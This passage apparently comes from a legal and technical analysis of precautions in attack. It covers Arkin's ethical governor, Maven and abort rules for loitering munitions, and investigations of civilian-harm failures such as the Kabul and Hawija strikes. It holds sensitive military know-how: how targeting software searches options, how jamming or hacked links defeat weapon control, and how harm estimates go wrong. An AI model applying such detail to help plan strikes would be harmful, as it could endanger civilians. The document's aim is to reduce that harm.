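An attack with an estimate above the cut-off could still be lawful, but a more senior commander, or in some cases the defense secretary or the president, had to approve it. In 2015 and 2016, Gersten sometimes asked the head of Central Command for permission to exceed the cut-off. Gersten said the general left the decision to him "100 times out of 100".

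The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman said it had been neither effective nor useful. Gersten thought a fixed number could not account for the confusion and speed of war. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero went far beyond the law and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Garlasco objected that a limit is of little use if nobody compares the estimates with the number of people who actually die.

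Supporters valued the cut-off because it made commanders stop and think. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called it a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about acceptable harm. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the cut-off was lower. Gersten's superior never refused him, which weakens the case for the cut-off as a check by senior commanders. But it may still have had an effect, because other officers may have changed their plans to avoid having to ask.

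A cut-off cannot replace the comparison of options, though it would be easy to put into software. In the invented case with an empty building, a limit of ten would allow A, B and C, and a limit of five would allow B and C. Under either limit, the force would still have to choose among the options allowed. With a limit of zero, the result for C might depend on whether the program rounds 0.3 down. A general bias in the estimates also affects a cut-off more than a ranking. If every estimate is half the true figure, a limit of five in practice allows ten deaths.

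A force can reduce this bias by comparing its estimates with what happened. A second Defense Daily article presents the argument that recalibration would help whether the estimates are too high or too low. Commanders give up attacks that would harm few civilians when the estimates are too high, and approve attacks they would otherwise change or refuse when they are too low.

### Arkin's ethical governor

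The best-known attempt to write these choices as an algorithm is the "ethical governor". The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed it in the late 2000s, with funding from the US Army, and demonstrated it in simulation. The governor is a program between the part of an armed robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It works in six steps:

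1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if any prohibition applies.
4. It checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack on this kind of target. If they do not, it blocks the attack.
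5. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would cause the least harm without breaking a prohibition.
6. It checks whether that harm is acceptable for a target of this importance. If it is, the attack goes ahead. If not, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon, and blocks the attack when no weapons are left.

Whenever the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason so that a person or the robot's planning software can look for an alternative. For step 6, the designers used a table with five grades of military importance. At the lowest grade, the governor allows no incidental harm, and at the highest it allows even "high" harm. The designers chose these values only for the demonstration.

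In one test, the simulated aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery. In another, it found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position for a large bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the expected harm was low enough for the target's grade.

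The taxi case shows a flaw in the search. The governor started with the bomb because the designers had given it a 90 percent chance of destroying such a convoy, compared with 20 percent for a missile. It compared the bomb's release positions and kept the least harmful one. Because that position was acceptable, it did not evaluate the missile. It also did not evaluate waiting to see whether the taxi would leave, because it searches over weapons and positions but not times.

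The same thing would happen in the invented headquarters case. The governor would start with A and choose it if six deaths were acceptable for that target, without looking at B. It would never find C. In effect, the governor would be using the proportionality test to choose the weapon, an approach Quéguiner rejects. The designers could fix this by having the governor evaluate every option, including later times, before choosing. But they would then need to set a tolerance for lost success, which the original design avoids by always preferring the most effective weapon.

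The design has other weaknesses. The "high" entry in the table would let the governor accept severe harm for any target in the top grade, although the proportionality rule has no such exemption. The cemetery rule is stricter than the law, which protects cultural property itself but does not generally make soldiers immune because they are near it. This error is less worrying because it spares people, but it shows that the list of prohibitions is a programmer's interpretation of the law.

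The designers also assumed that the robot could identify targets accurately and report how certain it was. Arkin conceded that this is hard even for people, but expected that robots might eventually do it better and so reduce civilian casualties. That is possible, and image recognition has improved greatly since then, but recognizing vehicles more accurately would not help the governor determine who is sleeping in an office building.

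The governor compares its certainty with thresholds that people set before the mission. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject such fixed thresholds, including for the duty to take precautions, because they do not reflect how targeting works in practice. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian raised the related problem that a system that learns from examples needs precise labels for lawful and unlawful attacks, but the law may be vague on purpose.

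A defender of the governor could reply that soldiers also make these judgements badly, and that explicit rules can at least be inspected. This is an advantage, because anyone who reads the six steps can see that the program will miss option C, whereas a commander's reasons for overlooking it may never be known.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds a companion program called a responsibility advisor and considers the consequences of letting operators override the system. The governor's design allows for overrides, and changing the stored laws of war requires permission from two people. An override could be useful if a prohibition rests on an outdated map, but it could also let an operator remove the only rule protecting a hospital. To reduce this danger, the system could let a single operator stop an attack but require a second person's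 agreement to lift a prohibition.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Keeping Autonomous Weapons Ethical* (2018) describes a later call for fast-acting "AI Guardians" to oversee autonomous weapons. This software could intervene more quickly than a person. But if the guardian used the same population table as the weapon, it would approve the same mistaken night attack. To catch the mistake, it would need its own evidence about who is in the building.

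### Software that matches weapons to targets

Armed forces already use software for parts of this choice. American analysts estimate civilian harm with the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which includes an older tool and automates more of the work than that tool did. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to measure how much any single tool reduces civilian casualties. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He argued that such statistics are practical and necessary, given the differences between predicted and actual harm.

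The Maven Smart System also recommends ways to attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials said Maven had helped choose the weapons used against Iran. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Users can also have it list targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, and rank them by strategic importance.

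Klare does not report whether Maven compares these options by the civilian harm they would cause. A ranking by strategic importance covers only half of Article 57(3), since a force also needs to know which of two similarly important targets would endanger fewer civilians if attacked. Choosing the best-placed unit could also conflict with the duty on means and methods, if the nearest aircraft carries a larger bomb than one that is 20 minutes away.

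Software of this kind could make the duty easier to carry out. According to the White House, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If planners considered three options for each target, they would need more than 1,000 harm estimates a day. Software could produce these quickly and include options that a tired planner might overlook, such as waiting until a school day ends. It would then be hard for a commander to claim that comparing the options was not feasible.

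The order in which the program displays the options would also affect the commander's choice. In the headquarters case, a commander in a hurry will probably choose A if the program lists the fastest option first, but B or C if it starts with the least harmful option within the agreed tolerance. The program should also display the age of the occupancy data beside each estimate, since C belongs at the top only if someone has recently checked that the building is empty at night.

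## Calling off an attack and warning civilians

Article 57(2)(b) obliges an attacker to call off or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that going ahead would be unlawful, either because of what the target is or because of the harm to civilians. For example, a force that has verified its target and chosen its weapon with care may learn, a minute before impact, that a bus full of people has stopped outside. Suspending the attack means waiting until the facts change, such as when the bus drives off.

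The clause covers fewer cases than it seems to. If two people walk up to an important target, the expected harm rises, but unless it becomes excessive, the clause does not require stopping the attack. The separate duty to minimise incidental harm may still require a delay if the weapon can circle for five minutes at no military disadvantage while they walk away. A programmer who coded only the clause would leave out this delay.

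### To whom it must become apparent

The treaty does not specify who has to notice that an attack should be called off. In *Chapter 5* of its handbook for soldiers, the Government of Canada requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if they "become aware" that the target is protected, and not to attack when in doubt. These orders are sensible for a person, but if they were the whole duty, a force could comply by launching weapons that nobody watches, because nobody would become aware that a target was protected.

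Suppose a weapon with no link to its operators films children entering a yard ten seconds before impact, and investigators later recover the recording. To decide whether the children's presence became apparent, it seems best to ask what would have become apparent if the force had kept the best watch it feasibly could. Under that reading, a force gains nothing by failing to watch. The reading also fits the customary rule, under which parties must do everything feasible to cancel an unlawful attack. One could instead argue that nothing became apparent because no person saw the children in time, or that the children were apparent to the attacking force because its own equipment filmed them, though the latter is a strange use of the word if the software had no category for children.

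The duty to call off an attack is the basis for the ICRC's demand that users be able to supervise and deactivate an autonomous weapon. Lawyers who would let the weapon complete the legal analysis similarly say that it must be able to call off an attack in response to an outside message or what its own sensors detect, and that the weapons review should test this ability.

One objection is that many ordinary weapons fail this requirement. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre pointed out in 2015 that nobody has ever been able to recall a projectile, and the law does not ban artillery. But a gunner chooses where a shell will land, and it usually lands within a minute or two. When a weapon searches for three hours, most of the changes that could make an attack unlawful happen after launch.

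### What an abort procedure needs

The weapon has to keep sensing both the target and its surroundings. A camera that zooms in on a vehicle during the approach may lose sight of the pavement beside it. Facts that a camera can't show, such as a ceasefire, can reach the weapon only through a communications link.

The weapon also needs a condition for calling off the attack. The simplest is to stop whenever an unexpected person appears in the area that the explosion would affect. This is stricter than the proportionality rule, but it needs no estimate of military advantage. A looser condition needs a limit on the number of people present. For example, a commander who expects one civilian death, and would accept three for this target, could have the weapon stop if it counts more than three people. If the target loses its military value during the flight, that limit becomes too high, and someone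 would have to send the weapon an update.

A weapon that calls off an attack needs a safe way to stop. The NATO pilot who noticed a church in 1999 could steer the weapon into nearby woods, but a city centre may have no empty ground within reach. A drone can climb away and circle, but it has to come down somewhere when its battery runs low. Disarming the warhead helps, though an unexploded drone is still dangerous to whoever finds it. The ICRC asks for weapons without supervision to have a self-destruction mechanism, and a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose.

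An enemy can exploit the link used to call off an attack. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, the attacking force redirects one of its missiles in flight after learning something new about the target. The enemy hacks into the network and redirects two others. A link that accepted only stop commands, not new targets, would limit what an intruder could do.

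Designers have to choose what an autonomous weapon does when it loses its communications link. Suppose a force loses the link in 400 attacks, and a bystander arrives in 2 percent of them. If the weapons continue, they endanger bystanders in eight attacks that nobody can stop. If they abort, the force gives up 400 attacks to avoid those eight, or 50 for each dangerous attack avoided. On a market street where bystanders arrive in 30 percent of attacks, it gives up only about three for each. The commander should therefore set the default for the location before launch.

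Making weapons abort by default when they lose contact with their operators also gives the enemy an easy defence, because anyone with a jammer could stop every attack. One compromise is to let a weapon that loses contact continue only against a target that a person has already chosen. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy contained this rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. The 2023 version also requires autonomous weapons to stop or consult an operator if they cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area.

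### The last seconds

In April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia, and a passenger train came onto the bridge while the first bomb was in flight. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the crew member guiding the bomb was concentrating on the aiming point and saw the train less than a second before impact. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought the crew member might have had longer, but probably less than seven or eight seconds. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again, and at least ten people died in the two strikes.

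The committee did not recommend an investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the second attack involved recklessness. The duty to cancel matters much more for that attack, because the crew knew about the train before releasing the second bomb, whereas they may have had no time to react with the first.

On-board software could react faster than a person watching by video, though it might recognise less. In an invented example, a weapon's final approach lasts 20 seconds, and it can turn away until three seconds before impact. The person needs four seconds to receive the image and react, while the software needs 0.2 seconds. A bystander is equally likely to appear at any moment of the approach. The person notices nine bystanders in ten and the software seven in ten, and their mistakes are independent. The last column assumes that the weapon continues its attack without the person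 when the enemy jams the link.

| Who can stop the weapon | Bystanders spared, link always works | Bystanders spared, link jammed in 40% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A person watching a video link | 59% | 35% |
| Software with an abort rule | 59% | 59% |
| Both | 76% | 69% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

The person has 13 seconds to notice a bystander in time to stop the attack, and the software has almost 17. The software's speed here almost exactly makes up for its worse recognition, so a small change in either figure would put the person or the software ahead. Using both is better, provided that either can stop the attack on its own.

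Manufacturers have sold loitering munitions, which circle before they strike, both with and without a way to call them off. AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" feature on its Switchblade that lets the operator abort an attack. Israel Aerospace Industries built the Harpy to find and attack radars without an operator. Its later Harop added a video link so that a person could break off the attack.

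### Automated final guidance in Ukraine

Jamming has pushed both sides in Ukraine towards the compromise default. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the two armies had used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. The ICRC does not count a drone that only locks onto a chosen target as an autonomous weapon. But if the link fails after lock-on, the operator can no longer call off the attack, and the drone will continue unless it has its own abort rule.

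The operator may also have little basis for the choice. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes praise for software that picks out a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it. A pilot who confirms a box on the screen at that distance can hardly tell whether the people in a truck are soldiers. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported in September that the technology could not yet fully replace operators.

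On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall and exploded while Bubynets was running away.

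Ukrainian officials said that they had examined the drone's code and found which objects it was trained to recognise. They also said that they had found no antennas for contact with an operator. The reporters photographed computer modules from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. If it had no such antennas, nobody could have called off the attack after launch, whatever selected the final target.

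An abort rule would have been a poor remedy for this attack. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia was aiming at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, so the people who programmed the drone had apparently violated the principle of distinction before it took off. But a drone sent to attack a fuel depot that supplied an army would still need to recognise people as well as fuel tanks.

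Ukraine may have used a weapon with no communications link and no rule for calling off an attack. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy describes ten quadcopters that flew towards Russian positions with no video or connection. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Human pilots flew over afterwards and found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. His account is the only public evidence of the test, which Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and treats as unconfirmed.

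UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages, although the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons. A Ukrainian commander quoted in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. However, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

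### Whether a machine would hold fire better

A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching man is armed may be killed. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has long argued that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself. It can let the man come closer, and if it waits too long, the force loses a machine. Software can also track an aiming point without overlooking a train, provided someone has trained it to recognize them.

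The argument about self-protection is sound, but it supports uncrewed weapons in general, not just autonomous ones, because a drone pilot several kilometres away is not in danger from the man either. Kramer reports that pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets. This gives armies a reason to remove them, but it has little to do with whether they fire too early.

Some experts told Kramer that weapons should eventually be required to carry AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit. Whether this would protect civilians depends on what the new weapon replaces. A drone that spares half the bystanders is better than a shell that spares none, but worse than a piloted drone that spares 59 percent.

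The opposing argument is that a weapon may detect signs of surrender or injury without correctly identifying what they mean. The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states read a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, read it as a wish to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it, and a wounded soldier may lie still or wave incoherently. The law protects all of these people once they are out of the fight, and their status can change within seconds.

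People do sometimes recognize such signs through a camera. The Wall Street Journal reported that in May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The crew held back their explosives and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he did. He would have had no chance to surrender to Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters, which flew in the same region about a year later.

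Software that recognises raised hands could probably be built without much difficulty, at least for clear video. Detecting a child entering the frame should be easier still. It is harder for designers to think beforehand of every sign that an attack should stop, whereas a person can respond to one that nobody listed. A broad rule to stop whenever something unexpected appears would cover more of these signs, but an enemy could exploit it by staging surprises. Such a rule would be far more practical for a weapon that attacks only radars than for one that attacks soldiers, who have good reason to behave unpredictably when a drone approaches.

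### Warnings by telephone and text

A warning gives civilians a chance to leave before an attack, and calling off the attack protects those who have come too close. To be effective, a warning has to reach civilians in time, and they have to understand what is in danger, believe the warning and have somewhere safer to go. The exception to the duty to warn for attacks that depend on surprise would usually cover an attack on a mobile missile launcher, which could drive away, but not an attack on a bridge.

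The United Nations mission that investigated the 2008–2009 Gaza war accepted that some of Israel's telephone calls, leaflets and broadcasts had persuaded people to leave, particularly when they were specific. But it found many of the recorded calls and leaflets too vague to be credible. Some directed people to city centres that were also under attack. The mission also concluded that "roof knocking", in which a small explosive hits the roof before the main strike, was a form of attack rather than an effective warning.

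In December 2023, Israel published a map that divided Gaza into hundreds of numbered blocks. Residents could open the map through a code on leaflets. This made the warnings more precise, but residents needed a charged phone and an internet connection, and electricity and networks were often down. During Israel's attacks on Lebanon in September 2024, the head of the Lebanese state telephone company reported more than 80,000 suspected Israeli attempts to call people and tell them to leave. That count does not show how many people answered or whether they had time to leave.

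Automated calls can therefore meet the standard, and software could improve them by choosing the right language and reporting which calls failed. The software should not treat a warned building as empty. If recorded calls reach 70 percent of a building's 200 residents and half of those leave, the forecast of harm should still include the 130 people who remain.

A weapon that selects its own target makes specific warnings difficult, because nobody knows beforehand which building or vehicle it will hit. A force could warn a whole district, but people can't stay away from their homes for as long as a drone might be searching. According to the ICRC, losing the ability to warn civilians, like losing the chance to intervene, may oblige the force to choose another feasible weapon.

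## Why precautions fail, according to civilian harm investigations

When someone reports that an American attack hurt civilians, the military can investigate the report in a civilian harm assessment, but it publishes few of these in full. *The New York Times* obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 such assessments through records requests and lawsuits. Azmat Khan's articles for the newspaper, which appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, draw on them. The assessments cover air strikes in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible. The newspaper visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, it found the exact point of impact and surviving witnesses.

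Researchers have also studied this material with the military's cooperation. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), written for an assessment that Congress ordered, draws on interviews with more than 80 people and a random sample from over 3,000 military documents. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents from several wars. Larry Lewis worked on both studies and Khan also interviewed him, so these sources are not fully independent.

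### How often each failure occurs

Lewis and Ilachinski divide accidental harm into misidentification, where the attacker mistakes civilians for the target, and collateral damage around a real target. In most of the cases they reviewed, the attacker expected no civilian harm. The proportionality rule could not have prevented these deaths, because the commander had no expected harm to weigh against the military advantage.

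Khan counted how often several causes appeared in the 216 credible cases and at the sites the newspaper visited. An attack can have more than one cause, so the columns do not add up to 100 percent.

| Cause | Credible cases in military files | Casualties in military files | Incidents at visited sites | Casualties at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians mistaken for fighters | 4% | Not given | 17% | Almost a third |
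| Civilians present but undetected | A fifth | Slightly under a fifth | 37% | Almost three-quarters |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon's release | More than half | 10% | Not given | Not given |
| Secondary explosions | Not given | Almost a third | Not given | Half |

The visited sites are a small sample, and a single very deadly attack can change the last column a lot. Still, the difference between the military files and the visited sites probably reflects more than chance. Aerial cameras record a man who walks into a street much better than a family under a roof. If there were 100 deadly attacks in open streets and 100 on buildings, and video revealed 90 percent of the street attacks and 10 percent of the building attacks, the files would contain 90 street cases and 10 building cases. A developer who relied on those files to choose a safeguard would build a detector for passers-by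 and might never work on one for occupied houses.

Misidentification is even harder to detect from the air, because a dead farmer mistaken for a fighter stays recorded as one unless someone asks his neighbours. Lewis and Ilachinski found misidentification in about half of the incidents in Afghanistan, where American troops were on the ground. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Lewis and a colleague had already warned that the military was likely to undercount misidentification in wars with few ground troops.

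### Civilians taken for fighters

An attacker may misinterpret a person's appearance or behavior. CNA describes soldiers in Afghanistan who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In early 2017, an American aircrew in Mosul attacked a dark car at an intersection because they believed it was a car bomb. The car belonged to a family fleeing the fighting, and the strike killed seven civilians. An image classifier would probably have made the same mistake, because the crew identified the car correctly but was wrong about what was in it.

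A surveillance team can also lose the right vehicle in traffic, or give another unit a location that the unit then matches to the wrong house. Software is better suited to catching this kind of error. Lewis and Ilachinski propose an alert when the vehicle on the screen no longer matches the one the team was following. The alert could not help if the team had chosen the wrong vehicle to begin with.

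At the sites Khan's newspaper visited, misidentification was as common in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. Khan attributes much of the misidentification to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. In November 2016, a special operations team in Syria was looking for an explosives factory when it saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. The team struck a truck that had left the compound. When the truck set off further explosions, the team treated them as proof and received approval to strike three buildings. The military's own review later contradicted nearly all of the original intelligence.

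Software can have the same bias if it counts only suspicious signs. Suppose a program looks for four signs that a driver is preparing an attack, such as loading heavy containers or stopping at a particular building. Each sign occurs on 80 percent of attackers' days and 40 percent of ordinary drivers' days, independently of the others. Among 10,000 cars, ten of which belong to attackers, about four attackers and 256 ordinary drivers would show all four signs. A match on all four would sound convincing, but about 98 percent of the drivers who matched would be ordinary. The program needs data on how civilians behave in that city, which militaries often lack. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, American analysts record visits to suspected enemy locations but have no equivalent process for places that suggest a driver is harmless.

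### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, a few days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone team followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile. The team believed the driver was about to attack the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike. His team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), and studied the same intelligence that the strike team had used. The full report is classified, but Said publicly blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, and called the result an "aggregate process breakdown", as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul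 drone strike* (2021).

The *Times* later published 66 partly redacted pages of a formal military investigation, and the British monitoring group Airwars (2023) compared them with earlier cases. One official had counted the way Ahmadi "carefully" and "gingerly" loaded the car as a reason to strike, but Ahmadi was collecting water for his work. Officials first took a large second explosion as evidence of a bomb, but later thought a propane or gas tank was the more likely cause. Trees and an overhanging roof had blocked part of the camera's view of the courtyard.

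Lewis and Ilachinski used the strike to test their ideas for software before Said published his findings. The car had reportedly stopped at the office of Ahmadi's aid organisation, which was registered with the American government's aid agency. A program that checked each stop against a list of aid offices, schools and clinics could have given the team a reason to doubt its theory, while one that checked only against suspected enemy locations would have strengthened the theory if the office was near one.

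They also suggest an alert and an automatic pause when people enter the target area. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that Said found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch. Two minutes is plenty of time for software to raise an alarm and for a person to stop the attack, but it is less certain that software would have detected the children. Said had weeks to examine the data, as he told reporters, while the strike team had hours.

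Said also found that better communication between the decision-makers and their support staff might have raised more doubts about the strike but, in The Truth International's words, "may not have prevented it." This seems right, since telling an already convinced team about a doubt may not change much. Software could make doubts harder to ignore by requiring a written answer to each objection before weapon release.

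Poor communication between units was a problem well beyond Kabul. In some of the cases Khan studied, civilians were visible in the video but nobody mentioned them in the messages before the strike. In Iraq, according to McNerney and colleagues, advisers in the field, the cells that directed strikes and the headquarters above them all used different digital maps. A shared map would help if it showed everyone the reports of civilians, but it would also spread any false label, and people might mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

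### Civilians nobody saw

Before dawn on 19 July 2016, American special operations forces bombed what they believed were three staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. About 200 villagers had been sheltering in four houses there, as they had every night for a month. The military concluded that 7 to 24 civilians might have died. Khan's newspaper investigated in Tokhar in December 2018 and found that more than 120 civilians had died.

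Some analysts assumed that people would leave their homes when they heard aircraft, but neighbours often gathered in one house for safety, and other families slept indoors through the day during Ramadan. Analysts sometimes watched for as little as 11 seconds before concluding that no civilians were present.

If the people in an occupied house step into a drone's view once an hour on average, an 11-second scan has a 0.3 percent chance of catching them. A 95 percent chance would require three hours of watching. Software that detects people in video would repeat the analysts' mistake if it reported "0 civilians" after 11 seconds. It could instead report how long the camera had watched and how likely it was to have missed someone. At Tokhar, a program that counted people entering the houses each evening might have done better, since villagers said that drones had been overhead for weeks. But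 it would also have had to recognise those people as civilians, and the strike team believed that the people it saw gathering were fighters.

Better analysis of existing footage could have prevented some deaths. In Ramadi in 2015, a team struck a building after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" inside. Reviewers who watched the 17 minutes of grainy video on a 62-inch screen saw that the object was a child. In Mosul in January 2017, a weapon malfunctioned and only part of a building collapsed. Reviewers later saw four adults and four children moving inside, but the strike team had not reported any civilians. A second strike destroyed the rest of the building. Some of the people inside survived, and the military counted eight civilians killed in the incident. Software that reused the civilian count from before the first strike would have allowed the second. A rule that blocked a second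 strike until someone had searched the new footage for survivors could have saved some of the civilians.

Drone crews often miss people who walk into the target area after a weapon's release because the camera is zoomed in too closely. Lewis and Ilachinski report that operators tend to zoom in just before an attack and so lose sight of the street. In one strike at a funeral in Mosul, the military zoomed in with both of the aircraft it had over the target, and two civilians were injured. Software watching the same narrow picture would have missed them too, so the useful automated check is to keep a second camera on the wider area. That requires spare drones, which were scarce in Mosul and Raqqa. Some crews spotted passers-by without a spare drone. In one Mosul case, operators called off an attack twice because of passers-by before carrying out a strike that killed a man pushing a cart.

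### Old records and unexpected blasts

In March 2017, American forces attacked two supposed Islamic State headquarters, a police station and a weapons factory in Tabqa, Syria, and killed at least ten civilians. The intelligence on each headquarters came from a single report several months old. Commanders had postponed the attacks until allied troops reached the town, and the military had only one or two minutes of video of each building. A program that only checked whether the buildings were on the target list would have approved both. An expiry date on the records or a minimum number of sources would have required a new check.

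The no-strike list can fail in the same way. In February 2017, the military took a hospital in Mosul off the list because it believed that civilians had left the area. Analysts had seen children at the hospital in images from the week before the strike, but decided that attacking at night would solve the problem. Four civilians died. Checking the target against the list would not have helped, because the hospital was no longer on it. Software could have kept the deleted entry visible and reopened the question of whether civilians had left when the children appeared.

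The deadliest errors about blast effects involved explosives stored at the target. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in a strike that the American military had planned. Dutch rules allowed no expected civilian casualties. Planners changed the weapons until their model predicted none, though apartment buildings stood nearby. The factory's explosives produced a shock wave that extended more than 750 feet, and as many as 70 people died. Many belonged to displaced families who had moved into empty houses in the industrial zone.

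An optimisation program would have repeated this mistake faster. If its model leaves out secondary explosions, as the standard American method does, the program can search thousands of options and find one with a predicted harm of zero without making anyone safer. A rule could have caught the problem by requiring a separate estimate whenever the target file contains words such as "bomb factory" or "ammunition". The military could have foreseen the danger in at least half of the strikes with secondary explosions whose sites Khan's newspaper visited. But the rule would have missed the danger in Mosul in March 2017, when more than 100 civilians died in a building that held explosives the planners did not know about.

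Hawija also shows that a count of deaths can leave out much of the harm. PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) treats the direct harm there separately from indirect and longer-term harm. A model that predicts only the blast's direct effects would miss the other two kinds.

### A 2024 strike in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for the strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and *The Independent*, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His family said he was standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit it.

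Central Command told the investigators that a comprehensive internal inquiry had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting. It then said that it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Both statements could be true if nobody had recorded the use of AI, but then the inquiry's finding would be very weak evidence that AI was not used.

The role of AI in his death is therefore unknown. Software may have found the car, but the crew could not have learned from a correct detection that a man was standing next to it at night. The failure might also have been in the intelligence about the car or in the final check of the street. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American harm assessments, and none so far has examined the technology used to choose the target.

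### How monitors count, and why the totals differ

Airwars starts with local news and social media, much of it in Arabic, and works out where and when each reported attack took place. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the UN mission in Afghanistan have interviewed survivors, medical staff and local officials. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine publish only the deaths and injuries they have verified, so their totals are minimums. Military assessors work mainly from strike records, aerial video and intelligence, and their results can differ greatly from those of outside investigators.

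| Place and period | Military count | Independent count |
|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2019 | 21 deaths | 490 to 1,118 deaths |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 deaths | 559 deaths |
| Battle of Raqqa, 2017 | 240 casualties, including 178 deaths | 774 to 1,600 casualties |
| Campaign against Islamic State, totals published by February 2022 | 1,417 deaths | At least 8,168 deaths |

The last row comes from *Coalition's 'request for information' system in the spotlight* (Piper, Dyke and Varghese, 2022), and the other rows come from McNerney and colleagues. Michael McNerney said his team found Airwars' procedures "very rigorous" and the military's "flawed by comparison" (Tritten, 2022, *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*).

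Part of the gap arises because aerial video doesn't show people under roofs. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010 in which reviews of aerial video had missed the civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found some. The sample is small. The problem grows as a war moves into cities, where more strikes are aimed at buildings. Airwars' *UK Inquiry into Mosul and Raqqa* (2018) reports that the share of British strikes aimed at buildings rose from 32 percent in East Mosul to 63 percent in Raqqa.

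Assessors have also treated missing video evidence as evidence that nobody died. The official test is whether casualties are "more likely than not", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *CY2023 Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection With U.S. Military Operations*. But McNerney and colleagues found that assessors often wanted positive proof from military sources for strikes on buildings. After a strike on a school in Raqqa in March 2017, the military rejected reports of civilian deaths because it had no images of the deaths. It reversed its decision when Human Rights Watch provided interviews with local people.

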